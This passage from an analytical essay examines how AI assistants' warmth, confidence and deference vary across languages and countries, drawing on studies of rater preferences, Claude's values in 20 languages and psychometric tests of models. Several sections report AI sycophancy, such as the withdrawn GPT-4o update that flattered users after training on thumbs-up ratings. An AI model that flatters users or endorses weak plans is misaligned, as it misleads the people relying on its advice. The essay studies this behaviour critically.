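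The evidence about the cause is better in the second case, because OpenAI described it. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

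Giving more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can make an assistant flatter much more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward signal scores a flattering answer 0.30 lower than a frank one, while users' ratings score it 0.50 higher. If the ratings make up 10% of the total, the flattering answer scores 0.22 lower overall. With $\beta$ = 10 and both answers equally likely at the start, the assistant then flatters about 10% of the time. If the ratings make up 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher, and the assistant flatters about 55% of the time.

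Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style. The company went with the users' ratings and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. People can enjoy each compliment and still tire of an assistant that compliments everything, but a thumbs-up records only the enjoyment. OpenAI also conceded in the statement that with 500 million weekly users from every culture, "a single default can't capture every preference."

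### How much raters like agreement

The GPT-4o case suggests that people reward flattery, but the preference looks weak in most ratings. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had an AI model grade answers on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena. The gap was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues gathered in their five countries using deliberately varied answers.

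Much of this preference was also appropriate, since many of the users were right. The Arena's voters were less discriminating about moral and personal matters, where they favored agreement by 23.4 points when the user's claim was invalid. On such claims, Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred answers that pushed back, by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that how much raters prefer agreement depends on who they are, what answers they see and what they are asked to do. They think this weakens the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

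Their figures do weaken it, but a weak preference can still have a large effect after optimization. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and the Arena, more than the 56% in the pooling example. Agreement also involves content as well as manner. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that when reward models favor agreeable answers, they may partly be rewarding an encouraging, unhedged style. An assistant could warmly tell the bakery owner that the plan will fail, but ratings of ordinary answers seldom separate an answer's warmth from its verdict.

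*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly what training on such ratings does, by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the pooled PRISM ratings. Two years after the original study, 530 of the same raters, from 52 countries, talked to the tuned model and the original model without knowing which was which. They preferred the tuned model, which was also wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. PRISM's raters were more international than most, though still disproportionately Western, so a taste for this manner is probably not confined to Americans.

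Developers can also reduce flattery. By the measure in *Feedback Forensics*, Gemini 2.5 Pro complimented users' prompts much more than GPT-4o did (0.55), while Gemini 3 Pro did so about as much as GPT-4o (−0.03). OpenAI's chat models went from 0.20 with GPT-5 to about zero with GPT-5.3. Ratings therefore influence an assistant's manner but don't fully determine it.

### Whether ratings record stable preferences

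A more basic objection is that raters may have no settled taste to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that ratings may not reflect genuine preferences. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever is on their minds.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked in PRISM for near-identical exchanges that the same person had rated more than once. In 20% of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater greeted a model with "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and at different times rated it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attribute such swings to raters having no real preference, since a routine greeting gives them nothing to have a view on. But a greeting is arguably almost all manner, so a preference about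 manners should show up there. If so, the example is more troubling, because this rater apparently had no stable view of a cheerful greeting.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested stability more systematically in *Moral Change or Noise?*, though on a very different subject. They repeatedly asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. On average, people changed their answer to the same question 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult. Choosing between two bakery replies that contain the same advice may well be difficult too, because neither is clearly better.

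Instability of this kind weakens a preference in the data but does not reverse it, as long as the errors are random. If raters would choose the confident answer 60% of the time, and a fifth of their choices are coin flips, the recorded rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.60 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.58$$

The difference in reward falls from 0.41 to 0.32, and somewhat stronger optimization makes up for the drop. Systematic errors are more dangerous. In a second dataset, about harmful requests, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, so excluding them would raise the average. Nobody has shown whether inconsistent raters favor a particular manner.

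Several results suggest that the pooled preferences are real. MultiPref's two sets of expert ratings came from different mixtures of people, and the strength of each trait differed between them by no more than 0.02. The same was true of the non-experts. The people whose 2023 ratings were used to train the PRISM-X model still preferred it two years later.

The evidence for individual tastes is weaker. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM's raters differed consistently in how much they rewarded length, and that those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. But most raters had only about six conversations, too few to estimate their tastes well. Knowing who the rater was improved predictions of unseen choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model of raters in general improved them by 1.11 points. Kirk and colleagues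 found that tuning a model on each person's ratings added little to tuning it on everyone's.

This matters for any attempt to find a culture's standard in preference data. Random errors average out over a group, so a few hundred raters from one country could reveal a shared taste in manners even if each of them is erratic, but only if they saw a real choice of manners. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing raters a few items twice. To test manner, these could be pairs like the two bakery replies, shown again some weeks later in the opposite order. One country's raters might choose differently from another's on average and yet be no more consistent than chance on the repeats. The difference would then more likely come from how they did the task than from what they like.

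## How the same assistant behaves in different languages

Most public preference data comes from conversations in English, but the bakery owner may write in Hindi, Russian or Japanese, and the same model will usually answer. If the model's manner changes with the language, the way it changes is a clue to whose standard it follows. Interpreting the change also requires knowing how speakers of those languages talk.

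### Three predictions

If companies export one culture's manner, as some critics think, an assistant should sound much the same in every language. An assistant that had absorbed each language's norms, from its training text or from raters who speak the language, would change its manner between languages about as much as people do. Its manner could also change for reasons that have little to do with norms. It might imitate a stereotype of the language's speakers, or its developer might have trained it thoroughly in English and only lightly in Hindi.

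Let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be how warm the assistant is in languages A and B, and let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be how warm good human advisers are in those languages. Then

$$m_A - m_B = k\,(h_A - h_B) + u$$

where $k$ is how closely the assistant tracks differences between people, and $u$ is any further difference that people do not show. With an exported manner, both are zero. If the assistant follows local norms, $k$ is near 1 and $u$ near zero. A stereotype can exaggerate a real difference, which pushes $k$ above 1, or invent one, which adds to $u$. Uneven training also adds to $u$, and its effects should depend on how much training each language received.

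As an invented example, say human advisers average 3.0 out of 5 for warmth in one language and 3.5 in another. An assistant that scores 4.2 in both has carried the same manner from one language to the other. Scores of 4.2 and 4.7 would match the difference between the human advisers, although the assistant would still be much warmer than the advisers in both languages. Scores of 4.0 and 5.0 would double the difference.

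Two languages are never enough to estimate $k$ and $u$ separately, because any gap between them could come from either. With 20 languages, a researcher could plot the assistant's warmth against people's and fit a line. The slope would estimate $k$, and the scatter around the line would show how much of the variation is unrelated to people's warmth.

### Claude in 20 languages

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, a July 2026 study of 309,815 real conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, such as advising on whether to take a new job. The study sampled equally from three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and from the 20 languages people use most on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more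 rigor in Russian*, the conversations all took place within two weeks in May 2026.

Anthropic took 3,307 values it had identified in Claude's replies in earlier research and grouped them by hand into 339. Claude then labeled each of the 339 as present or absent in every conversation. A statistical technique condensed the labels into four axes, based on which values tended to appear together. For example, warm replies were often encouraging and positive, and less often rigorous and accurate, so warmth and rigor became opposite ends of an axis.

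Many of these "values", such as encouragement, positive framing and brevity, describe how Claude talks more than what it thinks is right. The axis from warmth to rigor comes closest to measuring an upbeat tone. The axis from candor to execution relates to confidence, because Claude emphasizes its own uncertainty at the candor end and gives a more polished, confident answer at the execution end.

These were the languages nearest the ends of each axis:

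| Axis | Nearest one end | Nearest the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth to rigor | Hindi and Arabic (warmth) | English and Russian (rigor) |
| Candor to execution | Dutch (candor) | Indonesian (execution) |
| Deference to caution | Arabic (deference) | English (caution) |
| Depth to brevity | English (depth) | Arabic (brevity) |

Claude's behavior differed most between languages on warmth versus rigor and on candor versus execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humor and more often affirmed people's ideas and work. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. In Dutch, it more readily admitted its errors.

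In a similar example from Anthropic, a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker each ask Claude to assess the same business plan, and one of them might end up thinking better of it than the other. In the bakery's case, the missing rent could sound like a small detail to add in one language and a serious objection in the other.

These results fit poorly with the simplest version of the export theory. If Claude's upbeat tone were an American habit carried abroad, English should be near the warm end, but it is near the rigor end. However, the positions are relative to the average conversation in the sample, not to a human adviser, so Claude could be effusive in all 20 languages and only slightly less so in English. Because warmth and rigor share an axis, a language can also land near the rigor end if Claude asks for more evidence in it but is just as kind.

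The four axes together capture 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed, after adjustment for differences in what users asked and how. Most of what distinguishes one conversation from another, in any language, therefore lies outside these axes. The 15% figure does not measure how much of Claude's behavior language explains.

The three models also differed from one another, and the sizes of those differences give a sense of the scale. On average, Sonnet 4.6 leaned 0.17 standard deviations toward warmth and Opus 4.6 leaned 0.10 toward rigor. If positions on the axis follow a bell curve, the probability that a random conversation with Sonnet 4.6 is warmer than a random one with Opus 4.6 is about

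$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.17 + 0.10}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.58$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, and the $\sqrt{2}$ appears because both conversations vary. On the axis from deference to caution, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were 0.38 standard deviations apart, so the Opus conversation would be the more cautious about 61% of the time. These are small gaps, yet users had already commented that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models. The gaps also show that a company's house manner can change from one release to the next, so the findings about Hindi or Dutch may not hold for later versions of Claude.

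### What the controls leave out

People who write to Claude in Hindi may want different things from those who write in Russian. Anthropic therefore adjusted its comparison of languages for each conversation's task and topic and for the values the user expressed.

That is the right comparison for testing whether the language itself makes a difference, but it may understate the difference users experience. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of Hindi-speaking users and 30% of English-speaking users are effusively polite, and that Claude responds to such politeness by becoming 0.5 units warmer. This mirroring alone makes the average Hindi conversation 0.15 units warmer than the average English one. If Claude is also 0.10 units warmer in Hindi toward equally polite users, the total gap is 0.25, but the gap after adjusting for politeness is only 0.10.

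The adjustment can also miss differences between users. Anthropic notes that Claude may respond to signs of someone's age, profession or region, including subtle ones in tone and style. If the people who use Claude in Hindi are younger than those who use it in Russian, some of the apparent effect of language could be due to age.

### Norms, stereotypes or uneven training

Anthropic does not know why the languages differ. One possibility it raises is that training Claude to express consistent values works better in languages with abundant data. Another is that Claude picks up a professional's manner in a language if much of the training text in that language is professional writing.

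If uneven amounts of training fully explained the differences, English responses should show the most of whatever traits the company trains for. Claude's constitution asks for warmth, caution and honesty, among other things. In English, Claude is as cautious as this predicts and also leans toward candor, but English is among the languages where it leans least toward warmth. Uneven training could still explain this if developers have worked hardest to reduce flattery in English, the language of the best-known complaints about it. Claude's warmth in Hindi would then partly be an older default that later training reduced less. This is a guess, but a developer could test it by comparing successive versions of a model in English and Hindi.

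Claude may also be following the conversational norms of each language, as Anthropic suggests. Its warmth and courtesy in Hindi and its demanding manner in Russian could reflect real differences between good advisers in those languages, or they could reflect stereotypes. The study compared Claude only with itself and included no conversations with human advisers, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

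It is also unclear how much variation is desirable. The constitution does not specify how Claude's values should vary between languages, and Anthropic says that deciding this would mean weighing the views of the people who speak them. Some variation may be considerate, but a Hindi speaker whose plan gets gentler criticism than it needs is getting worse advice.

### Measuring warmth in two languages at once

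The labels themselves could be biased. A compliment that sounds lavish in English may be routine in Arabic, and a model reading both might mark the Arabic reply as warm when an Arabic speaker would notice nothing unusual. If $p$ is the true share of warm replies, $s$ the share of warm replies that the labeler recognizes, and $f$ the share of other replies that it wrongly calls warm, then the measured share is

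$$\text{measured share} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose half of Claude's replies in Hindi and half in English are warm. If the labeler marks 80% of the warm Hindi replies as warm ($s = 0.8$) and 20% of the others ($f = 0.2$), it reports that 50% are warm. If $s$ is 0.7 and $f$ is 0.1 in English, it reports 40%. The ten-point gap comes entirely from the labeler's different error rates in the two languages.

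Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under study, also did the labeling. The Decoder reports that the company reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out some bias between languages. Translation is a sensible test because it keeps the content the same, but a reply translated from English into Hindi also keeps much of its English manner and may lack the polite phrases that a labeler is most likely to misjudge. Checking for this bias would require native speakers to rate replies that Claude wrote in their own language.

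An AI judge could also hide a real difference. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) had two AI agents hold ten-turn conversations and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate one agent's apparent Big Five traits on a five-point scale. GPT-5.2 wrote 1,080 conversations in English and 1,080 in Japanese. The conversations covered every combination of six personality instructions, three roles (a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics store and a customer there) and three styles (emotional, rational or unspecified). Some specified neither a personality nor a style, so they fairly approximate the model's default manner.

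The results were broadly similar in the two languages, with noticeable differences only in particular combinations of personality, role and style. At face value, this supports the idea that assistants carry one culture's manner into other languages. East Asians report being less extraverted than northern Europeans do, so an assistant that followed East Asian norms should seem less outgoing in Japanese.

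The judge, however, read both sets of conversations with the same instructions in English. It may have rated the Japanese conversations against what is typical of Japanese speakers, much as people answering a questionnaire compare themselves with their neighbors. In that case, the agent could have become more reserved in Japanese without its score changing. Nagao and colleagues checked the English ratings against those of a second AI judge. For individual conversations, the two judges' scores correlated at .90 for neuroticism but only .50 for agreeableness. The scores would have to correlate in Japanese too before anyone could rely on a comparison of friendliness. The five trait scores also don't show whether the agent ended its sentences with the plain *da* or the polite *desu*.

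The experiment gives clearer evidence about roles. In the English conversations with no style specified, the role accounted for about 42% of the variation in how open the agent seemed, and an explicit instruction to be open accounted for about 25%. With no personality specified, the agent seemed more conscientious in the electronics store and more open in casual chat. An assistant advising a shop owner has a role somewhat like a salesperson's, and the conventions of that role may keep its manner similar in several languages. If a study compared Japanese small talk with English product advice, the difference between these roles would look like a difference between languages.

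### Self-descriptions in Chinese and English

Questionnaires don't need an AI judge because the model answers each item with a number. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a Big Five test and six other questionnaires in Chinese and English. Six models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and three (DeepSeek-V3.2, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and Kimi-K2) came from Chinese developers. The researchers told the models to answer as AI systems. In April 2026, each model answered all 157 items five times in each language, with a fresh session for every item.

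The favorable profile also appeared in languages other than English. Most models described themselves as open, calm, conscientious and agreeable. They generally scored higher than people on all four traits, and their scores were more tightly clustered. Models' and people's scores overlapped most on extraversion, the trait on which GPT-5 had also looked ordinary.

Each model also kept much of its profile when the language changed. Shao and colleagues trained a program to recognize the nine models from their answers in one language, then tested it on the other. It identified the right model up to 78% of the time when trained on English and tested on Chinese, and 73% in the other direction, compared with 11% by chance. Within a single language, the best result was about 84%. GPT-5.4 changed least between languages, while both Gemini models, DeepSeek and Kimi changed more.

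The changes that did occur can be compared with the research on people described earlier:

| Trait | East Asians' self-reports compared with northern Europeans' | Feelings valued in Hong Kong compared with European Americans | Models in Chinese compared with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Lower | Less excitement | Higher |
| Emotional stability | Lower | More calm | Lower |

If the models followed how people in East Asia describe themselves, they would have become less extraverted in Chinese, but they became more extraverted. If they followed the feelings people in Hong Kong want to have, they would have become calmer and less excitable, but they became less calm and more excitable. Only the drop in emotional stability matches the human data, and national differences in that trait are less certain. The comparison is rough because neither Hong Kong nor East Asia as a whole represents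 everyone who writes in Chinese. Still, the results give little support to the idea that these models follow Chinese norms when they describe themselves in Chinese.

A stereotype that Chinese speakers are reserved would not produce this pattern either, at least for extraversion. That leaves uneven training or some feature of the test as possible explanations.

### Translated and unanswered questions

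All nine models read the same Chinese translations, so one badly matched statement could push all their scores in the same direction. If the Chinese wording of "I talk a lot" is milder than the English, it is easier to agree with, and every model will look more extraverted in Chinese. A shift shared by many models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Shao and colleagues did find that the direction of the shifts was partly the same for models from Chinese and other developers.

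Psychologists can use bilingual participants to check a translation, but even bilinguals may feel different in their two languages. A simple check for models is to write several independent Chinese versions of each statement. If a model's answers differ as much between two Chinese versions as between Chinese and English, the apparent effect of language is no bigger than the effect of wording.

Shao and colleagues also repeated the tests in June 2026 with instructions that were reworded but had the same meaning. The scores of GPT-5.4 and its smaller version changed relatively little, but some other models' scores changed more, and not always equally in the two languages. A model can therefore give nearly the same answers five times in a row and still change them when the instructions are rephrased, although some of the changes could also have come from updates to the models between April and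 June.

The models also failed to give usable answers to many items, and every model did so more often in English. Overall, 17.2% of English items and 9.5% of Chinese items went unanswered. For Kimi-K2, the figures were 34.1% and 6.5%. These counts understate how often a single attempt failed, because the researchers tried each item up to five times and kept the first usable answer. A statement that a model declined 70% of the time would go unanswered only about 17% of the time, since $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$.

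Missing answers can make a model's personality seem to differ between languages when it doesn't. Suppose a model would rate "Make friends easily" a 4 and "Am the life of the party" a 2 in either language. In Chinese, it rates both and averages 3. In English, it responds to the first item that an AI has no friends, rates only the second, and averages 2. The model then seems a full point more extraverted in Chinese, even though its ratings for the two items would be the same in both languages. On the Big Five test, a quarter of the extraversion items and more than a quarter of the emotional stability items had no usable answer, so the scores for the two traits that matter most here are among the least reliable.

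Declining to answer is part of how a model presents itself. Replying that a question about worry does not apply is a more modest claim than a rating of perfect calm. But the missing answers also include refusals and replies in the wrong format, so the English figures do not show that models present themselves more modestly in English.

### Values that change while manner does not

The same models shifted differently on the questionnaires about moral and social attitudes. In Chinese, they generally gave more weight to authority, loyalty and purity and less to fairness. They also scored higher on dominance, which here means approving of some groups ranking above others. The emphasis on authority and loyalty fits the common picture of Chinese collectivism, yet the models' self-descriptions were also more outgoing in Chinese.

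The study of GPT and ERNIE that MIT Sloan describes also concerns values and habits of thought. Both models emphasized ties to other people more in Chinese than in English. Because an American and a Chinese model changed in the same way, the language probably mattered more than the developer's nationality. This is some of the best evidence that assistants adapt to a language, and the direction of the change matches research on people. But it does not show that their default manner adapts, because an assistant can recommend consulting one's family in either an exuberant or a reserved tone.

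Other evidence suggests that even values adapt only partly. In the six-language experiment on moral judgments described earlier, the language changed the models' verdicts more than their reasoning. When users mention their cultural background, Claude Sonnet tends to adjust its tone and framing to suit that background while keeping the same position. Whether a test finds that the model adapted therefore depends on whether it measures the tone or the advice.

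Researchers can separate an assistant's manner from its message by keeping the message fixed. They could give a model the content of the bakery feedback, including the missing rent and the unrealistic number of returning customers, and have it write the reply in 20 languages. Native speakers would then rate the tone and how serious the problems sound. If the problems sounded serious in Russian but trivial in Hindi, that would show that the manner was changing the message.

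### Languages and countries

Arabic, English and Spanish are each spoken in many countries, and a single country can have many languages. An Indian bakery owner may write to Claude in English because it is the language of business. Claude would then lean toward rigor instead of the warmer manner it uses in Hindi. If the warmer manner is meant as a courtesy to Indians, this owner doesn't receive it. Someone who grew up in London and prefers bluntness would also get the warmer manner when writing in Hindi.

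One way around this is to name the country instead of changing the language. Dey, Khanter and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* with a test called *CulturalPersonas*, which covers Brazil, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the United States. For each country, they gave GPT-4o access to 30 highly cited academic articles and had it write ten social norms, then ten everyday scenarios for each norm. It also wrote five questions for each scenario, one per Big Five trait. In a Brazilian scenario, a player misses a crucial shot in a local football match in Rio. The agreeableness question is how the player might regain the team's trust, and the answers range from openly admitting the mistake to avoiding eye contact and shifting the blame. For each country, two students born and raised there checked the norms and a sample of the scenarios and questions.

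GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B then answered as someone "born and raised" in the country, with two of its norms included in the prompt. Dey and colleagues compared the distribution of the models' trait scores with that of people from the same country who had taken an online personality test. Their main measure was the Wasserstein distance, the average amount the scores in one group would have to move to match the other group's. If half the people in a country score 3 and half score 5, a model that always scores 4 has the right average but a distance of 1, because each score would have to move by one point. The measure therefore also detects when a model gives everyone in a country the same personality.

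When the models chose from fixed answers, their scores were 12 to 34% closer to people's on the *CulturalPersonas* test than on five existing tests. For Japan, the improvement was 16 to 34%. When the models wrote their own answers, which is more like how people use an assistant, the improvement over two existing tests fell to 4 to 17%.

This shows that models answer more like people from a country when the questions concern familiar local situations, but not that they do so by default, because the prompt told them whom to play and what that person's customs were. GPT-4o also wrote the norms, the scenarios and the possible answers, and its descriptions of Japan may differ from how people there see it in ways that two students would not notice.

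The human data came from 212,625 Americans but only 398 people in Japan and 98 in Saudi Arabia, all of whom had taken a personality test online. It also records how people describe themselves, not how they want an assistant to treat them. Someone who scores low on extraversion, for example, may still like a lively adviser.

For a closer human comparison, small-business advisers who work in Hindi, Russian, Japanese and English could each write feedback on the same weak bakery plan, as could the assistant. Native speakers would rate the replies for warmth, confidence and modesty without knowing which came from people. To separate the effects of language and country, some requests would come from Indians writing in English and from Hindi speakers living abroad. With enough languages, the ratings would supply the values of $h$ that the comparison of Claude's languages lacks, and the slope of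 the line would show how far the assistant adjusts to people rather than simply differing from one language to the next.

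## What users in different countries want, and ways to adapt the manner

People may want something different from software than from a person, so an assistant that matched the manner of human advisers in each country could still disappoint users there. Users may also not care much about its manner if the answer is useful. Researchers have begun to ask users what they want, mostly with short conversations, sample transcripts or imagined systems.

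### Humanlike chatbots in ten countries

The largest of these studies is *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025). Its 3,500 participants talked to GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food, each in a national language. The first of its two experiments had 1,100 participants in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, South Korea and the United States. After about four minutes of conversation, 80% said they would prefer a more humanlike system. When asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% whether it understood their point of view, 23% its speed, and fewer than 0.5% warmth.

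The second experiment had 400 participants in each of six countries: Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied two sets of features separately, which gave four versions of the chatbot:

| Features | Plain | Humanlike |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Robot emoji, quick and uniform replies, neutral tone | Human emoji and a local first name, replies of varying speed and length, colloquial tone with emojis |
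| Sociability | Factual and focused on the task | Empathy, warmth, friendly follow-up questions, adapting to the user's style |

On a five-point scale, people rated the version with both humanlike features 0.39 points more humanlike than the version with neither. The difference was statistically significant in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan.

To measure trust, the researchers gave each participant 100 points, worth real money, and let them send any number to the chatbot. The points tripled on the way, and the chatbot decided how many to return. Across the six countries, people sent about as many points to the most humanlike version as to the plainest. They wrote more to the humanlike version, but mainly because it wrote more to them.

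Some countries differed from this overall result. Brazilians who talked to a more humanlike chatbot were more willing to use it again, see it as a potential friend and say they trusted it. In Japan, the version with humanlike delivery but plain sociability had the opposite effect on all three. Japanese participants may have disliked its casual delivery, but this result doesn't show that they dislike warmth. An instruction to be informal could, for example, lead a chatbot to use plain verb endings, which strangers in Japan normally avoid. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did not test this explanation.

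They rightly call the country results exploratory. Nine measures of trust and engagement, six countries and three humanlike versions allow 162 comparisons with the plainest chatbot, and about eight of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Each version also had only about 100 users per country, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than roughly 0.4 standard deviations. So the evidence that a humanlike manner has no large effect on trust overall is stronger than the evidence that Brazil and Japan react in opposite ways. Sending points to a chatbot in a game is also quite different from relying on its advice about a lease.

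### Emojis in conversations about mental health

A comparison of the United States and China suggests that Americans do not always welcome a cheerful style. In *AI chatbots in mental Health*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed 394 Americans and 401 people in China transcripts of someone discussing anxiety or depression with ChatGPT. The transcripts varied in whether the replies had emojis, whether the person shared feelings or asked practical questions, and whether the conversation ended after one reply or continued.

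Petrova (2026) reports in *Mental health chatbots face a cultural divide over emoji use* that Americans rated the information as worse when the replies contained emojis. When the person in the transcript was sharing painful feelings, emojis also made Americans less willing to use such a service. Longer conversations improved their ratings on every measure. The Chinese participants gave higher ratings overall, and none of the three changes affected their ratings.

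Manner may still matter in China. Many Chinese ratings were already at the top of the scale, so a better style could not have raised them. The Chinese transcripts were also translated from the English ones, because ChatGPT's own Chinese replies were longer. Bilingual reviewers checked the meaning, but participants in China never saw the comforting replies ChatGPT itself wrote in Chinese.

### Connection and control

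When people imagine an ideal AI system, the differences between groups are larger. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 people in China. Each participant read about one of six future systems, such as a home manager or a tutor, then rated how important control and connection were and chose between nine pairs of descriptions. These are some of the results:

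| Preference | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of controlling what the AI does (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of feeling connected to it (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| It should keep a personal connection with people | 21% | 36% | 66% |
| It should have feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| It should behave differently in different situations | 33% | 40% | 89% |

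The differences between the Chinese and European American groups remained after Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. Differences in how people use rating scales could affect the first two rows, but this is less of a problem for the other rows, where people chose one of two descriptions. The samples were small, and none of the scenarios was about an ordinary chatbot. Ge and colleagues do not know whether these wishes predict how people behave with a real chatbot.

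People can want connection with an AI without wanting it to be exuberant. Jeanne Tsai, who also worked on this survey, had found earlier that people in Hong Kong value calm more than European Americans do, so a steady, attentive assistant might suit many Chinese users better than an excited one. And if 89% want an AI to behave differently in different situations, no single "Chinese manner" would be enough. African Americans' answers on connection fell about halfway between those of the other two groups, which is another reason not to treat a country as one audience.

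### Effects on users' own writing

An assistant's style can also change how its users present themselves. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Everyone wrote four short texts in English, one each on a favorite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote unaided, while others could press tab to accept suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

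The Indians who had suggestions took about 53% of their text from them, compared with 42% for the Americans. Agarwal and colleagues then measured how similar the Indian and American texts were, on a scale where 1 means the same in meaning and style. The average similarity was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. To see which group's writing had changed more, they compared texts written with suggestions in each country with unaided texts from the other. Suggestions moved the Indians toward the Americans' unaided writing ($d$ = 0.22) more than they moved the Americans toward the Indians' ($d$ = 0.12), though both effects are small.

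The email is the most relevant task here, because asking a boss for a favor calls for tact. A program trained to tell Indian from American emails was right 82.9% of the time when people wrote unaided and 60% when they had suggestions. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time in both conditions. The suggestions therefore removed most of the difference the program could detect.

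This experiment shows convergence, but it doesn't show that the Indians became more confident or less deferential, because Agarwal and colleagues did not rate the emails for those qualities. Stock phrases could explain much of the change. "Finds you well" was among the most common suggestions for the email, and it makes two writers sound alike without making either sound especially American. The researchers also didn't test whether people kept the new style once the suggestions stopped.

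If the effect lasts, it will be harder to judge later whether assistants follow local norms. An assistant could come to match Indian writing more closely because Indian writers had adopted its phrases.

### Five ways to adapt

Developers who want to suit more people have several options, which they can combine:

| Approach | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Set the manner by language or country | Sound evidence of what people there want | It treats individuals as typical of a group |
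| Learn it from the individual | A record of the person's conversations | It invades privacy or learns to flatter |
| Let users choose | Clear options that are easy to find | Many people may never change the default |
| Recruit local raters | People who know local norms, and a real choice of manners to judge | Company guidelines or pooling erase their tastes |
| Keep one manner everywhere | A decision about whose manner it should be | It suits some groups much better than others |

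The survey by Ge and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how much setting the manner by country would help. Suppose an assistant has equal numbers of Chinese and European American users and can be either personal or impersonal. An impersonal assistant would suit 79% of the European Americans but only 34% of the Chinese, or about 57% overall. Making it personal in China would raise the total to about 73%. That is a large gain, but the manner would still be wrong for a third of the Chinese users and a fifth of the European Americans. It would also be wrong for the 36% of African Americans who wanted a personal connection.

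For those users, the default is a stereotype. Someone who writes in Hindi gets extra encouragement because other Hindi speakers like it, or because a developer believes they do. If people who write in Hindi see only warm replies, developers cannot learn from their ratings that some of them would have preferred a blunt one. Claude is already warmer in Hindi than in English, though there is no evidence so far that Hindi speakers asked for this. It is therefore better to treat a user's language as a first guess about manner that the user can easily correct, and developers should occasionally test other manners in that language.

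Learning from each person avoids judging people by their group. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15 to 30% from personalization on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text, but the gains for conversation in the follow-up to PRISM were small. Developers also have to be careful about what they count as a sign of approval. In the six-country experiment, people wrote more when the chatbot did, so developers who took long messages as a sign that users like long replies could be measuring the effect of the chatbot's own wordiness.

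A detailed record of someone's tastes is also sensitive. Gârbacea warns that a model could infer a person's health, politics or finances from it, or use it to persuade them more effectively. The proposed safeguards include letting people see, correct and delete what the system has learned about them, and having the system ask when it is unsure.

Letting people choose for themselves requires less data. It is also technically easy, since Murthy and colleagues found that a short instruction can change an assistant's tact a great deal. If even a fifth of the dissatisfied users in the example above switched, the share of users suited would rise from 57% to about 65% under the single impersonal default, and from 73% to 78% under the country defaults. But a setting may change an assistant's tone without changing its judgment. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*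 (2026) reports that prompting alone does not reliably remove sycophancy, so an assistant set to "blunt" might still approve of a bad plan in fewer words. Some products offer no setting, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that people who use built-in writing suggestions cannot tell the model what style they prefer.

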